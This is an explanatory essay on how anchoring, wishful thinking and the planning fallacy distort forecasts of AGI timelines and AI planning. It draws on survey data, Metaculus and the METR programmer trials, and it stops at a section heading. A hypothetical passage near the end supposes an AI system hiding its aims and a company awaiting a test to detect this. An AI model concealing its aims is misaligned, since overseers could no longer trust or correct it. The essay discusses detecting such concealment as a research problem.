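Anchoring has survived replication better than many findings in psychology. In 2014 the Many Labs project, led by Richard Klein, repeated four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions in 36 samples totaling more than 6,000 people. All four effects were larger than in the original study. However, the anchors were true statements, so it was reasonable for people to give them some weight. For example, some participants were told that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York, and others that it is less than 6,000 miles away. The project is therefore weaker evidence for the effect of uninformative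 numbers than for the effect of anchors in general.

The effect is much less reliable when people see a number but don't have to compare anything with it. Noel Brewer and Gretchen Chapman reported in 2002 that small changes to the procedure could remove this version of the effect. Experiments on prices have also had mixed results. Dan Ariely and colleagues reported in 2003 that arbitrary numbers strongly affected how much money people wanted for listening to an unpleasant noise. When Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment in 2014, they found a much weaker effect. A date on a conference poster will probably have little effect on a planner's forecast, while opening a meeting with "Do you think AGI will come before or after 2030?" will probably have more.

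Anchoring affects professionals too. In a 1987 study, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents tour a house and value it, using information packs that differed only in the asking price. The agents' valuations followed the asking price almost as closely as those of business students, with an anchoring index of about 0.41, against 0.48 for the students. Most of the agents denied that the asking price had influenced them.

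Economic forecasters have more practice and faster feedback than almost anyone who forecasts AI. Sean Campbell and Steven Sharpe (2009) studied professional forecasts of monthly American economic statistics from the 1990s and 2000s and found that they were too close to the figures for recent months, which made part of the error predictable. Bond traders seemed to have learned to correct for this bias, because prices reacted only to the part of each surprise that the bias didn't explain. The forecasts stayed biased despite monthly feedback, and nobody can yet learn to correct AGI forecasts the way the traders corrected these.

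### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest series of forecasts from AI researchers comes from the research group AI Impacts. The table lists sample sizes from its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* alongside the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% probability. In the survey, "full automation of labour" means the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

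| Survey run in | Researchers | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2022 round's date for high-level machine intelligence was first published as 2059, and the researchers later corrected it by a year. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first round, put full automation 122 years after 2016, which gives the 2138 in the table.

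Each round sampled people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. The sample came from two conferences at first and from six publication venues starting in 2023. The response rate fell from 21% of 1,634 people in 2016 to 10% of 19,874 in 2024. According to Portfolio, the researchers think their latest sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

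Two gaps between survey answers look like anchoring. In 2023, the forecasts of people who named years differed by 17 years from those of people who gave probabilities for fixed dates. Answers about tasks also differed from answers about occupations.

### Why the wording effects don't prove anchoring

Anchoring could produce the first gap. People asked to name a year may start from today and not move far enough forward, while those shown "10 years", "20 years" and "50 years" have more distant dates in mind from the start.

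But Tversky and Kahneman compared the same two kinds of question, and their result doesn't quite match the AI survey's. One group named values that they thought a quantity had a 10% chance of falling below, or of exceeding. A second group saw the first group's typical values and gave the odds that the quantity fell above or below them. Odds consistent with the first group's answers would have been 9 to 1, but the median was 3 to 1, as if people had started from even odds and adjusted too little. In the AI survey, a pull towards even odds would make the 10-year probability too high and the 50-year probability too low. That would widen the forecast but leave its middle roughly unchanged, whereas the survey's middle moved by 17 years.

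The difference could also come from how the two forms of the question let people express doubt, with no anchor involved. A respondent who has to name the year when the probability reaches 90% may feel that the question takes arrival for granted. A sceptic who answers for fixed dates can write 10%, 20% and 30%, and the fitted curve will then reach 50% later than any date in the question.

The gap between tasks and occupations has even more possible causes. Grace and colleagues point out that only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last that machines could do. Thinking first about the hardest job could well anchor people on a distant date. It could also remind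 them of real obstacles they had overlooked, in which case the later date would be the better forecast. Computer and mathematical jobs were the most common answers, so many of these AI researchers were thinking about work close to their own.

A proper test would change only the anchor. Researchers could randomly split respondents into two groups, ask one whether AGI will come before or after 2035 and the other whether it will come before or after 2085, and then ask everyone when they expect AGI. If the second group gave later dates, the anchor would have caused the difference. The two question forms in the AI Impacts surveys differ in too many ways to support such a conclusion.

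Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. But the wording doesn't explain why the 2023 dates were earlier than the 2022 dates, because even the fixed-date form gave 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years from both forms combined in 2022.

### Can a forecaster's revisions reveal anchoring?

A forecaster who adjusts too little will have to keep adjusting in the same direction. In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus turned this into a test, based on the rule that a rational forecaster can't expect to change a probability in a known direction. If someone gives AGI a 40% chance by 2040 but expects to say 50% next year, they already have a reason to say 50% now.

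The probability can still change when news arrives. Suppose a test result next month has an even chance of raising the forecast to 60% or lowering it to 20%. The average of the two is 40%, so 40% is the right forecast today. In symbols, if P₁ is today's probability and P₂ is the probability at a later date, the expected value of P₂, given everything known today, is P₁.

An anchored forecaster breaks this rule. If the evidence justifies moving a date from 2060 to 2040, but the forecaster closes only a quarter of the remaining gap each year, the first revision is 5 years, the second 3.75 and the third about 2.8. Anyone who noticed the pattern could go straight to 2040. Nordhaus found that successive revisions in several series of published forecasts tended to go in the same direction.

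The surveys' date for high-level machine intelligence has moved earlier three times in a row, by 1, 13 and 5 years. This is weak evidence of slow adjustment, because if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. The date for full automation moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022 before it moved earlier. Other surveys also break the pattern. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 whose respondents gave an even chance by 2040 to 2050, earlier than the 2061 date given three years later. However, that survey used an easier target and drew its respondents from different groups.

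AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) ran from June to August 2022, two years after GPT-3 had shown what larger language models could do, yet the combined date had hardly moved since 2016. In the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT's launch, it moved 13 years earlier. The forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by only one year on average between the two surveys, and 11 of them moved later. The jump in the combined date could mean that researchers had stuck to a familiar date for too long and then caught up. But if they had merely been slow to take in progress on particular skills, the task dates should have moved more, so they seem to have changed their minds about how the skills add up to general ability.

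A 2019 survey provides another hint that researchers may already have a rough date in mind. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) defined human-level machine intelligence as machines collectively beating the typical paid worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks. This should be much easier than the AI Impacts definition, which requires machines to beat all workers at every task for less money. Yet the 50% date was 2060, almost the same as in the AI Impacts surveys before and after it. Respondents who considered the definition closely should have given an earlier date.

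A group's average forecast can fail the test even when each member's forecasts pass it. If half of a group hears some news this year and the other half hears it next year, the average moves twice in the same direction, although each person adjusted fully and at once. Pedro Bordalo and colleagues (2020) found that in forecasts of the American economy, the average typically reacted too little to news while individual forecasters typically reacted too much. The AI Impacts surveys mostly sample different people each time, so they can't show whether individual forecasters fail the test or only the average does.

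### Metaculus, and dates that drift later

The forecasting website Metaculus suits the test better because its users can update their forecasts on any day. One question asks about "weakly general AI", a single system that can pass several tests of conversation, reasoning and mathematics and learn an old video game. Another has stricter criteria that include robotics. Sarma and colleagues say that forecasts for AGI, defined by criteria like these, fell from 50 years away to five years away as of 2025. So large a fall over a few years would be hard to explain as a chance run of surprises, and it is consistent with forecasters repeatedly adjusting too little.

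Then, in 2025 and 2026, the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI moved to a later date. Anyone who had expected the old pattern to continue would have predicted another move to an earlier date. The earlier forecasts may still have been anchored, but the reversal shows that Metaculus users weren't always still catching up.

Forecast dates can also drift later for a more ordinary reason. The rule against predictable revisions applies to probabilities, but a rational forecaster's median date can move predictably. Suppose AGI has a 4% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived. The median wait is then 17 years. If a year passes without AGI, the median wait is still 17 years, so the median date moves a year later even though nobody has learned anything surprising. This effect may explain some of the Metaculus shift. It also makes a run of moves to earlier dates more striking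 than an equally long run to later ones.

To use the test properly, a researcher would track the probability each person gave to the same event by the same deadline, across many questions. The direction of the revisions isn't enough, because a rational forecaster might raise a probability by one point in nine months out of ten and lower it by nine points in the tenth, for an average change of zero. Choosing AI after the fact also biases the result, since forecasts about a technology that has just surprised everyone will have moved one way.

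### How a plan gets stuck to a number

Last year's budget is probably the most common anchor in planning. Suppose a government agency spent $10 million on testing AI models last year, but its officials would ask for $30 million if they had no earlier figure to start from. If the starting figure affected their request as strongly as the wheel affected guesses about the United Nations, officials who started from $10 million would ask for about $7 million less for the same work than officials who started from $30 million.

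A published year can do similar damage because it looks like a finding. A ministry that reads "2047" might design a retraining programme to finish in 2045, then bring it forward to 2040 when the next survey gives 2042, without asking whether the programme should depend on a single year at all. The year is also less certain than it looks. When Adamczewski pooled the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations, the combined forecast gave a 20% chance by 2048 and reached 50% only in 2073. An official who had seen that forecast first might have designed a very different programme from the same survey. A year is even more memorable when it appears in a title, as in *AI 2027*. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project whose title ends "in 2027 After All".

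People can anchor on a familiar technology as well as on a number. Those who write rules for AI naturally picture the systems they use now and imagine something a little better. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow 64-fold in two years, and a rule written for a slightly better chatbot may be out of date before it takes effect. Planners can also make the opposite mistake by anchoring on this year's growth rate and allowing too little for a slowdown. Sarma and colleagues warn against anchoring plans on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures". They also argue that yearly assessments, which can leave planners relying on a picture that is a year old, would be too slow if AI with very large effects emerged in the late 2020s.

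When people judge a plan with many steps, the chance that a single step succeeds can act as an anchor. In an experiment described by Tversky and Kahneman, people could bet on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with each marble put back after the draw. Most preferred the second bet, which wins only 48% of the time. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which wins 52% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman attribute these preferences to people starting from the chance of a single draw and not adjusting enough for the number of draws.

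A planner can make both mistakes about one project. If a new AI testing centre needs seven approvals, and each has an independent 90% chance of arriving on time, the centre will probably open late. If it then relies on seven safeguards that must all hold, and each has an independent 10% chance of failing, at least one will probably fail. Looking at the approvals and safeguards one by one makes an on-time opening seem more likely than it is and a safeguard failure seem less likely than it is.

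### When it is right to start from an earlier estimate

Starting from an existing number is often rational. Forecasters do this deliberately when they take a base rate from a reference class and adjust it for the case at hand, and someone who threw away every earlier estimate on hearing a piece of news would forecast badly. Small revisions alone therefore don't show bias.

How much weight a starting point deserves depends on how precise it is compared with the new evidence. Suppose a forecaster's earlier estimate for some milestone is 2047, with a typical error of 10 years, and new evidence points to 2035. If the evidence has the same typical error and is independent of the earlier estimate, the best combined estimate is halfway between them, at 2041. If the evidence is twice as precise, with a typical error of 5 years, it deserves four times the weight, and the estimate should fall between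 2037 and 2038. A forecaster who stops at 2041 in the second case has given the old number too much weight. The wheel experiment is clear evidence of anchoring because the number on the wheel deserved no weight. The estate agents' case is less clear because an asking price usually carries some information about a house.

Repeated estimates make the effect of anchoring harder to judge in forecasts about AI. If twenty forecasters start from the same published survey and adjust slightly, their answers will cluster around it. A twenty-first forecaster who treats those answers as independent will be far too confident and will add another answer to the cluster.

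In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it might take to train transformative AI by comparing it with "biological anchors", which are quantities in nature such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up or the computation evolution performed in producing the brain. These anchors are reference points that the forecaster chooses openly and gives reasons for, so the term doesn't refer to anchoring bias. They could still cause that bias if readers held on to the resulting date after the reasons for it had weakened.

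### What reduces anchoring

Paying people for accuracy or warning them about anchoring does little to reduce it. Payment didn't help in the wheel experiment, and in a 1996 study Timothy Wilson and colleagues found that people who had been told about anchoring still showed it. People can know about the bias without noticing it in themselves, as the estate agents' denials also suggest.

Considering the opposite has better support. Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer (2000) took a ten-year-old car to German mechanics and dealers, suggested a value of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks, and asked what they thought it was worth. The experts' average valuations differed by about 1,000 marks, an index of nearly 0.5. When the researchers first asked why the suggested value might be wrong, the difference shrank by about two-thirds, to about 350 marks, an index of 0.16. The question took almost no time, but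 this was one experiment about a familiar kind of object.

A planner who starts from a date such as 2047 could ask what would have to be true for AGI to arrive by 2032, and then what would have to be true for it not to arrive by 2070. Asking both is important because someone who argues only against a late date may swap one anchor for another.

The other remedy is to write down an estimate before seeing anyone else's. This can't remove anchors people already have, but it prevents a new one from affecting their first estimate. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich the same factual questions several times. Those who saw other people's answers between rounds gave more similar answers and became more confident, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate. The experiment measured social influence rather than anchoring alone, and the questions had known answers,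 so independent estimates may help AGI forecasts more or less than this result suggests.

A Delphi exercise protects the first round in this way but loses some of the benefit when participants read the summary of the group's answers. An organiser can limit the loss by publishing the first-round estimates beside the final ones. If the summary also gives the reasons behind the highest and lowest answers, participants have something to weigh besides the middle estimate.

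## Do forecasters and planners predict the future they want?

Collecting estimates separately stops forecasters from copying one another, but it doesn't help if they all hope for the same outcome. People often accuse AI forecasters of wishful thinking, which psychologists also call desirability bias, but usually their only evidence is that the forecaster would welcome the predicted outcome.

### Four explanations for an optimistic forecast

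If the head of an AI company says that a new system will be ready in two years and it takes four, wishful thinking could explain the error. So could the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate the time or cost of their own project despite knowing that similar ones overran. The head may also have given a date they knew was unrealistic to impress investors. Selection is another possible explanation, because people who honestly expect fast progress are more likely to start AI companies. Their heads will therefore tend to give early dates even if none of them is wishful or dishonest.

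| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Wishful thinking | Forecasts change when researchers change only how much people want the outcome |
| Planning fallacy | People are too optimistic about their own projects but not about other people's |
| Deliberate overstatement | Private forecasts, budgets or bets are more cautious than public statements |
| Selection | People expected early dates before they joined the field, and joining didn't change their minds |

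An optimistic error doesn't by itself point to any of the four. As Krizan and Windschitl (2007) explain in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, roulette players may expect a win because they mistakenly believe a number is "due", and someone may underestimate the risk of a disease because nobody has explained what causes it.

A link between people's hopes and their forecasts doesn't prove wishful thinking. Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected him to win. Some voters may have expected a victory because they wanted it. But others may have come to support a candidate because he looked likely to win, or may have read a newspaper that both praised him and predicted his success. Similarly, an engineer may expect AGI soon because she wants it, or may have come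 to want it after concluding that it was close.

### Do people expect what they want?

To show that people's wishes affect their forecasts, researchers have to vary what people want and keep everything else the same. In a 1951 experiment, Rose Marks told children what share of a pack was picture cards and asked whether they expected to draw one. When one card in ten was a picture card, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, but none did if it would lose them a point. Adults in a similar experiment showed a much smaller effect, expecting a marked card 61% of the time when it won points and 48% when it lost them.

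Krizan and Windschitl combined 12 samples totaling 841 adults who had predicted the outcomes of games of chance. Wanting an outcome multiplied the odds of predicting it by 2.26. At that rate, people who would otherwise predict a card half the time would predict it 69% of the time if they wanted it.

But the effect disappeared when people had to say how likely the outcome was. Across nine samples, the average difference between people who wanted an outcome and people who didn't was 0.01 standard deviations, and half of the individual effects went in the pessimistic direction. Someone who has to answer yes or no about a fair draw has no good reason to choose either answer, so they can choose the one they hope for, whereas someone estimating the likelihood can answer "50%".

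Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, found little evidence that people judge an outcome more probable because they want it. In four experiments, people estimated the chance of drawing one colour from a two-coloured grid or a jar of beads. Their estimates were no higher when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money. In two more experiments, people read stories about contests, such as parents fighting for custody of a child. Details that made one parent more appealing didn't make readers think that parent more likely to win, though promising readers a cash prize if one side won had a slight effect. In the last experiment, some people would earn a prize if the American stock market moved sharply that week, and others would earn one if it didn't. The first group thought a sharp move no more likely than the second group did.

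The two researchers concluded that wishes affect which evidence comes to mind, but not how people judge the evidence they have. A lawsuit offers far more evidence to choose from than a jar of beads. In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the file of a real accident case and randomly made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Both predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. The plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,500 higher than the defendants' when they learned their roles before reading the file, but only about $6,900 higher when they learned them afterwards. Most of the bias therefore seems to have arisen while people were reading.

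Evidence about AGI is much more like the lawsuit than the jar. Someone who wants AGI soon can dwell on rapidly rising test scores, while someone who doesn't can dwell on the simple tasks AI still fails. Both can then reason carefully from what they remember.

### Does experience cure it?

Small prizes may also be too weak to produce much wishful thinking. In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) therefore studied American football fans, who have strong preferences. They asked the fans to predict every game of the 17-week 2008 season, paid them for accuracy and posted their earnings each week. The analysis covers the 386 people who completed at least 14 of the weekly surveys.

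Fans picked their favourite team to win about 69% of the time and other teams about 50% of the time. The gap was still 16 percentage points after adjusting for how good the teams were and how well each fan knew them. It was larger when fans wanted a particular win more. Their optimism was as strong after four months as after four weeks.

The fans' predictions about their favourite team matched the results better as the season went on, because they got better at telling which games it was likely to win. But they still expected it to win too many. An AI forecaster could likewise get better at predicting the order of milestones while still putting all of them too early or too late.

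There is good evidence that fans' optimism about their own team is at least partly sincere, rather than just a show of loyalty. In *Is Optimism Real?*, Simmons and Massey (2012) offered 770 fans either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting one game. Fans chose their own team 81% of the time for $5 and 76% for $50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bias also remained among the 313 people whose answers to four further questions suggested that they sincerely believed their prediction. Simmons and Massey still think a small share of fans probably predicted wins they didn't expect.

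In the football studies, fans mainly picked winners, and hope affects such picks in card games too, so these studies don't overturn the results about probabilities. Answers to "Will AGI arrive by 2035?" are probably more prone to wishful thinking than estimates of the probability. But asking for probabilities may not eliminate wishful thinking outside the laboratory. Krizan and Windschitl found a small optimistic effect of 0.20 standard deviations across five samples in which people judged the likelihood of more natural events.

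Experts on the future seem to show the bias as well. *Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) analysed six Delphi studies in which experts gave probabilities for statements about the future. Compared with developments they felt neutral about, the experts gave higher probabilities to those they wanted and lower probabilities to those they didn't. The gap shrank over successive rounds but didn't always disappear. The experts' wishes weren't randomly assigned, so some may have wanted a development because they had good reasons to think it would work. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about forecasts from panels whose members hope for the same outcome.

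### Why people are late with their own projects

The planning fallacy is easier to demonstrate, because researchers can compare the predicted date with the actual one. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 Canadian students nearing the end of their final-year theses when they would hand them in. The 33 who submitted before the researchers' cutoff had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third of all 37 students finished by the date they had predicted. More than half missed even the date they gave when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as it could.

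Students who expected to take longer generally did. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, so a supervisor could have used the predictions to guess who would finish first.

In another of the experiments, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts concerned their plans, 3% possible future problems and 1% past problems. When the researchers asked why they had finished earlier projects late, students tended to give temporary causes specific to that project, but they gave more lasting causes for their friends' lateness. A company that blames its last missed deadline on a reorganisation may be making the same mistake.

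The researchers then tried a remedy on 123 students with a short computer assignment. Asking students to recall past assignments made little difference. Others also had to work out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and describe how that could happen. This removed the bias, and 60% of them finished by the date they predicted, compared with 29% of students who had no such prompt. Their predictions were still off by about two days on average, but were now as likely to be too late as too early.

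People without a stake in the project don't show the same optimism. When the researchers asked observers to predict another student's completion time, the observers overestimated it. Working in a team may increase optimism. *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) describes two studies of business students by Buehler and others, in which groups were even more optimistic about their completion times than individuals.

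Wishful thinking can worsen the planning fallacy. In a 1997 study by Buehler, Griffin and Heather MacDonald, people who expected a tax refund, and so had a reason to file early, were more over-optimistic about when they would file than people who expected no refund. The two biases are still distinct, because a student who doesn't care when an essay is finished may predict too early a date by imagining the work going to plan.

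### Flyvbjerg's remedy, and why it needs precedents

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, turned the use of past experience into a formal procedure called reference class forecasting. A planner finds similar completed projects and works out how far their costs or completion dates exceeded the original estimates. The planner then adjusts the new estimate enough to reduce the risk of an overrun to an acceptable level.

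Under guidance that Flyvbjerg helped write for the British transport ministry in 2004, railway planners who can accept a 50% risk of going over budget should add 40% to the estimated cost, and those who will accept only a 20% risk should add 57%. A railway that engineers expect to cost £200 million would get a budget of £280 million or £314 million. Planners don't have to identify what will go wrong, because the adjustments are based on the overruns of earlier railways, which already reflect problems such as strikes, bad soil and changes of mind.

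The procedure works whether the original estimate was wishful, careless or dishonest. Flyvbjerg thinks dishonesty is common. In 2002 he, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl reported that about nine in ten of 258 transport projects had cost more than forecast, and that forecasts hadn't improved in 70 years. They argued that honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes, so the best explanation was that promoters were deliberately giving low figures to get projects approved. But the football fans stayed biased even with quick feedback and payment for accuracy, so a lack of improvement is consistent with lying but doesn't prove it. Documents showing that promoters privately expected higher costs would be much stronger evidence.

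In his essay *Planning Fallacy* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, also recommends asking how long similar projects took and ignoring whatever seems special about the current one. He adds that the project must be broadly similar to earlier ones. An AI company can use this approach for a data centre, because builders have finished many large electrical and construction projects, and perhaps for a product launch, if it keeps records of past launches. It can't do so for the first AGI, because people disagree about which past cases to compare it with.

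Even where precedents exist, AI may make them less reliable by changing how long the work takes. A software team that now uses AI agents can't assume that its projects will overrun as much as they did in 2022. It could base its estimates only on recent projects, but it would have few of them.

### The developers who thought AI had made them faster

Programmers' own estimates of how much time AI saves them can be badly wrong. The best-known evidence is METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed programmers down by 19% while they believed it had sped them up by 20%. Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether the programmer could use AI.

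The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown from using AI was 2% to 39%. Before starting, the programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and their estimate barely changed after they had worked with it.

Wishful thinking may not fully explain the programmers' error, because outside experts who weren't doing the work were further off. When METR asked them to predict the result, economists expected a time saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers expected 38%. Programmers might enjoy using AI and want it to help, and some of the experts may have wanted it to succeed too. The experts may also have relied on earlier studies, which had found large savings on simpler tasks. The trial wasn't designed to find out why the forecasts and self-reports were wrong.

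In February 2026, METR reported different results from a second experiment, which it had begun in August 2025. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones an estimated 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero effect.

METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit because of selection. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without AI, and those may well have been the tasks where AI helped most. METR considers it likely that programmers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it can't say how much.

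### Is AI always 20 years away?

The best-known study of bias in AI timelines is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). It uses a database of 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave or implied a date for AI with roughly human mental abilities, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each to a single year.

They found that experts disagreed widely and that their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Both groups' predictions also resembled earlier ones that had failed. The most common prediction in both groups was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years.

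A forecast of about 20 years would suit someone exaggerating for gain, because the date is close enough to interest a funder and far enough away that the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it. But people may also say "20 years" without any such motive, because it is a round number that seems to fit a hard problem. The clustering of forecasts around 20 years is consistent with both explanations, but it is still a good reason to give little weight to a bare statement that AGI is 20 years away.

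The larger surveys since then haven't followed this pattern. In the AI Impacts surveys, the predicted wait for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. The latest figure is within the familiar range around 20 years, but the 2016 figure was more than twice that.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the claim that people predict AI will arrive just before they die. The writer Kevin Kelly named this the Maes–Garreau law, after two people who had noticed the tendency in predictions about future technology. Anyone who hopes that advanced AI will cure ageing would have an obvious motive for such a prediction. If the law were true, people who expected to live to 80 would tend to predict AI in about 50 years if they were 30, and in about 10 years if they were 70.

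Armstrong and Sotala found no evidence for this. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* gives the correlation between age and predicted waiting time in the same database as −0.017. Older people expected AI sooner, but age accounted for only about 0.03% of the variation in waiting times. This is good evidence against one form of wishful thinking, but it doesn't rule out others, because people of every age might want AI to arrive while it can still help their careers.

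The evidence of selection is better. People who think AGI is close have more reason to attend a conference about it. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, attendees of AGI conferences gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, compared with 2050 for the most-cited AI researchers.

Selection can have a large effect even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 computer science students expect AGI within 20 years. If 10% of those students and 1% of the others go to work on AGI, the recruits will include 20 who expect it within 20 years and 8 who don't. That is 71% of the recruits, compared with 20% of all the students. A poll of only people working on AGI will therefore give a misleading picture of what computer scientists think.

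The recruits could still be right, since people who understand a technology best may be the first to see that it is close. Selection can also favor skeptics, as when a newspaper looking for a critic of AI chooses someone with strong doubts. People who think AGI is far off may never bother to publish a date.

### How much should company leaders' motives count?

Company leaders have obvious reasons to predict rapid progress. An early date can attract investors and staff, and may persuade customers to sign up before a rival's product is ready. Sarma and colleagues note that some of these leaders expect AGI within one to four years, and recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. (Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft of that report, with people directing and checking the work.)

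But Todd judges that the leaders' recent forecasts were only slightly early, while most people without a product to sell expected slower progress than occurred. Ignoring the leaders because of their motives would have made a reader's forecast worse.

The motives may still have an effect. Leaders see unreleased systems, and this inside knowledge may have offset a good deal of exaggeration. They also control part of what they predict. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder and can reasonably expect a better result, which is why Krizan and Windschitl leave such cases out of their review. Similarly, a company that promises a better programming tool within a year can move staff and computing power to the project.

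Neither advantage helps as much with distant or vague claims. No company decides how quickly hospitals will adopt its products, or whether an unsolved scientific problem has a solution. People also have more reason to be careful when others can soon check their claims. So a leader's good record of predicting next year's models only modestly supports that leader's claim that AI will transform medicine by 2035.

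Investors and regulators could check for deliberate overstatement by comparing a company's public forecasts with its financial decisions. If a company tells the public that AGI is two years away but budgets internally for ten years of ordinary growth, it probably doesn't believe its own forecast. If it has borrowed heavily to build data centres that will pay off only if AI advances quickly, the forecast is probably sincere, though it could still be wishful. A company that fears strict regulation may instead prefer to make its systems sound less capable than they are.

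### Wanting things to stay the same, and fearing that they won't

Doubts about AI can be wishful too. A lawyer with 20 years of training has good reason to hope that machines won't soon do legal work, and an official whose department would need rebuilding has good reason to hope that AI progress is slow. A researcher who has spent a career arguing that today's methods can't lead to general intelligence would be embarrassed if they did. Predictions of continuity also tend to sound sensible, so people may check them for bias less closely than they check predictions of upheaval.

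Fear can make unwanted outcomes seem more likely. A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues randomly prompted some Americans to focus on what frightened them about terrorism and others on what angered them. The frightened group then gave higher probabilities for future dangers than the angry group. Someone who dreads advanced AI might expect it too soon for the same reason, or might prefer not to think about it and assume it is far away. People can also expect the worst to protect themselves from disappointment.

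Wishful thinking doesn't easily explain the early dates Daniel Kokotajlo gave for AGI before and after *AI 2027*, because he thinks AGI could be catastrophic. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. He presumably wasn't predicting rapid progress to raise the value of those shares. But fear could still have affected his dates, and he now has a reputation for having predicted rapid progress early.

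Critics can find a motive for almost any forecast about AI, so a motive is a poor reason to reject one, but it can help a reader decide what to check. The reader could ask an enthusiast which recent AI failures changed their timeline, and a sceptic which recent successes changed theirs. Someone who can't name any may be choosing evidence to suit a hope or a fear.

Researchers could also study the bias in AI forecasts more directly by asking people how likely they think each of several milestones is and how much they want it, then repeating the questions every few months. If someone's probability for a milestone rose whenever they came to want it more, with no relevant news in between, wishful thinking would be a reasonable explanation. The football study used a similar method, comparing fans' weekly wishes with their predictions.

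### When a plan depends on good news

Wishful thinking can enter a plan even when nobody states a wishful forecast. Suppose a company intends to release a powerful AI system in 24 months, provided its researchers have found a reliable way to tell whether the system is hiding its aims. The researchers' best guess is that this will take 18 months, so the plan seems to have six months to spare.

If their work overran by the same proportion as the students' theses, it would take more than 29 months, and the system would be ready over five months before the test for it. Theses are a poor precedent for AI safety research and probably understate the overrun, because the students knew how to write a thesis, while nobody knows whether a reliable test for hidden aims can be found at all. The right forecast therefore includes some chance that no such test is ever found.

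Setting a deadline doesn't remove this problem. In the computer assignment experiment, students given one week finished in 4.3 days on average, and those given two weeks took 9.1, so deadlines do make people finish sooner. But the assignment took about an hour and everyone could do it. A deadline can make researchers start earlier and work longer, but it can't guarantee a discovery.

OpenAI set such a deadline in July 2023, when it announced a "superalignment" team that would try, within four years, to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, and said that success wasn't guaranteed. It disbanded the team in May 2024 after both of its leaders left. The four-year goal was an ambition, not a forecast, so setting it wasn't necessarily wishful thinking. But any plan that relied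 on the team producing a result by 2027 would have needed revising within a year, for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the science.

Planners are especially likely to miss this kind of assumption when they work backwards from a release date. They schedule the safety result for when the company needs it, and after a few meetings people may treat that date as an estimate of when it will arrive. A planner can check by asking researchers who haven't seen the schedule how likely the result is by that date. If they say 40%, there is a 60% chance that the company will reach the release date without the result it needs, and the plan should already include what the company will do in that case.

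## What does scenario planning do, and does it improve decisions?

Scenario planners describe several futures that differ in ways that matter to a decision, then check how each option would turn out in each future. A company does a simple version of this when it decides in advance what it will do if it doesn't get the safety result it hopes for. Planners don't have to agree on which future is most likely, which makes the method attractive to people who plan for AI. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an essay from the AI research group Convergence Analysis, recommends using it alongside forecasting, on the grounds that neither expertise in AI nor forecasting methods yield reliable predictions.

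### From nuclear war to oil prices

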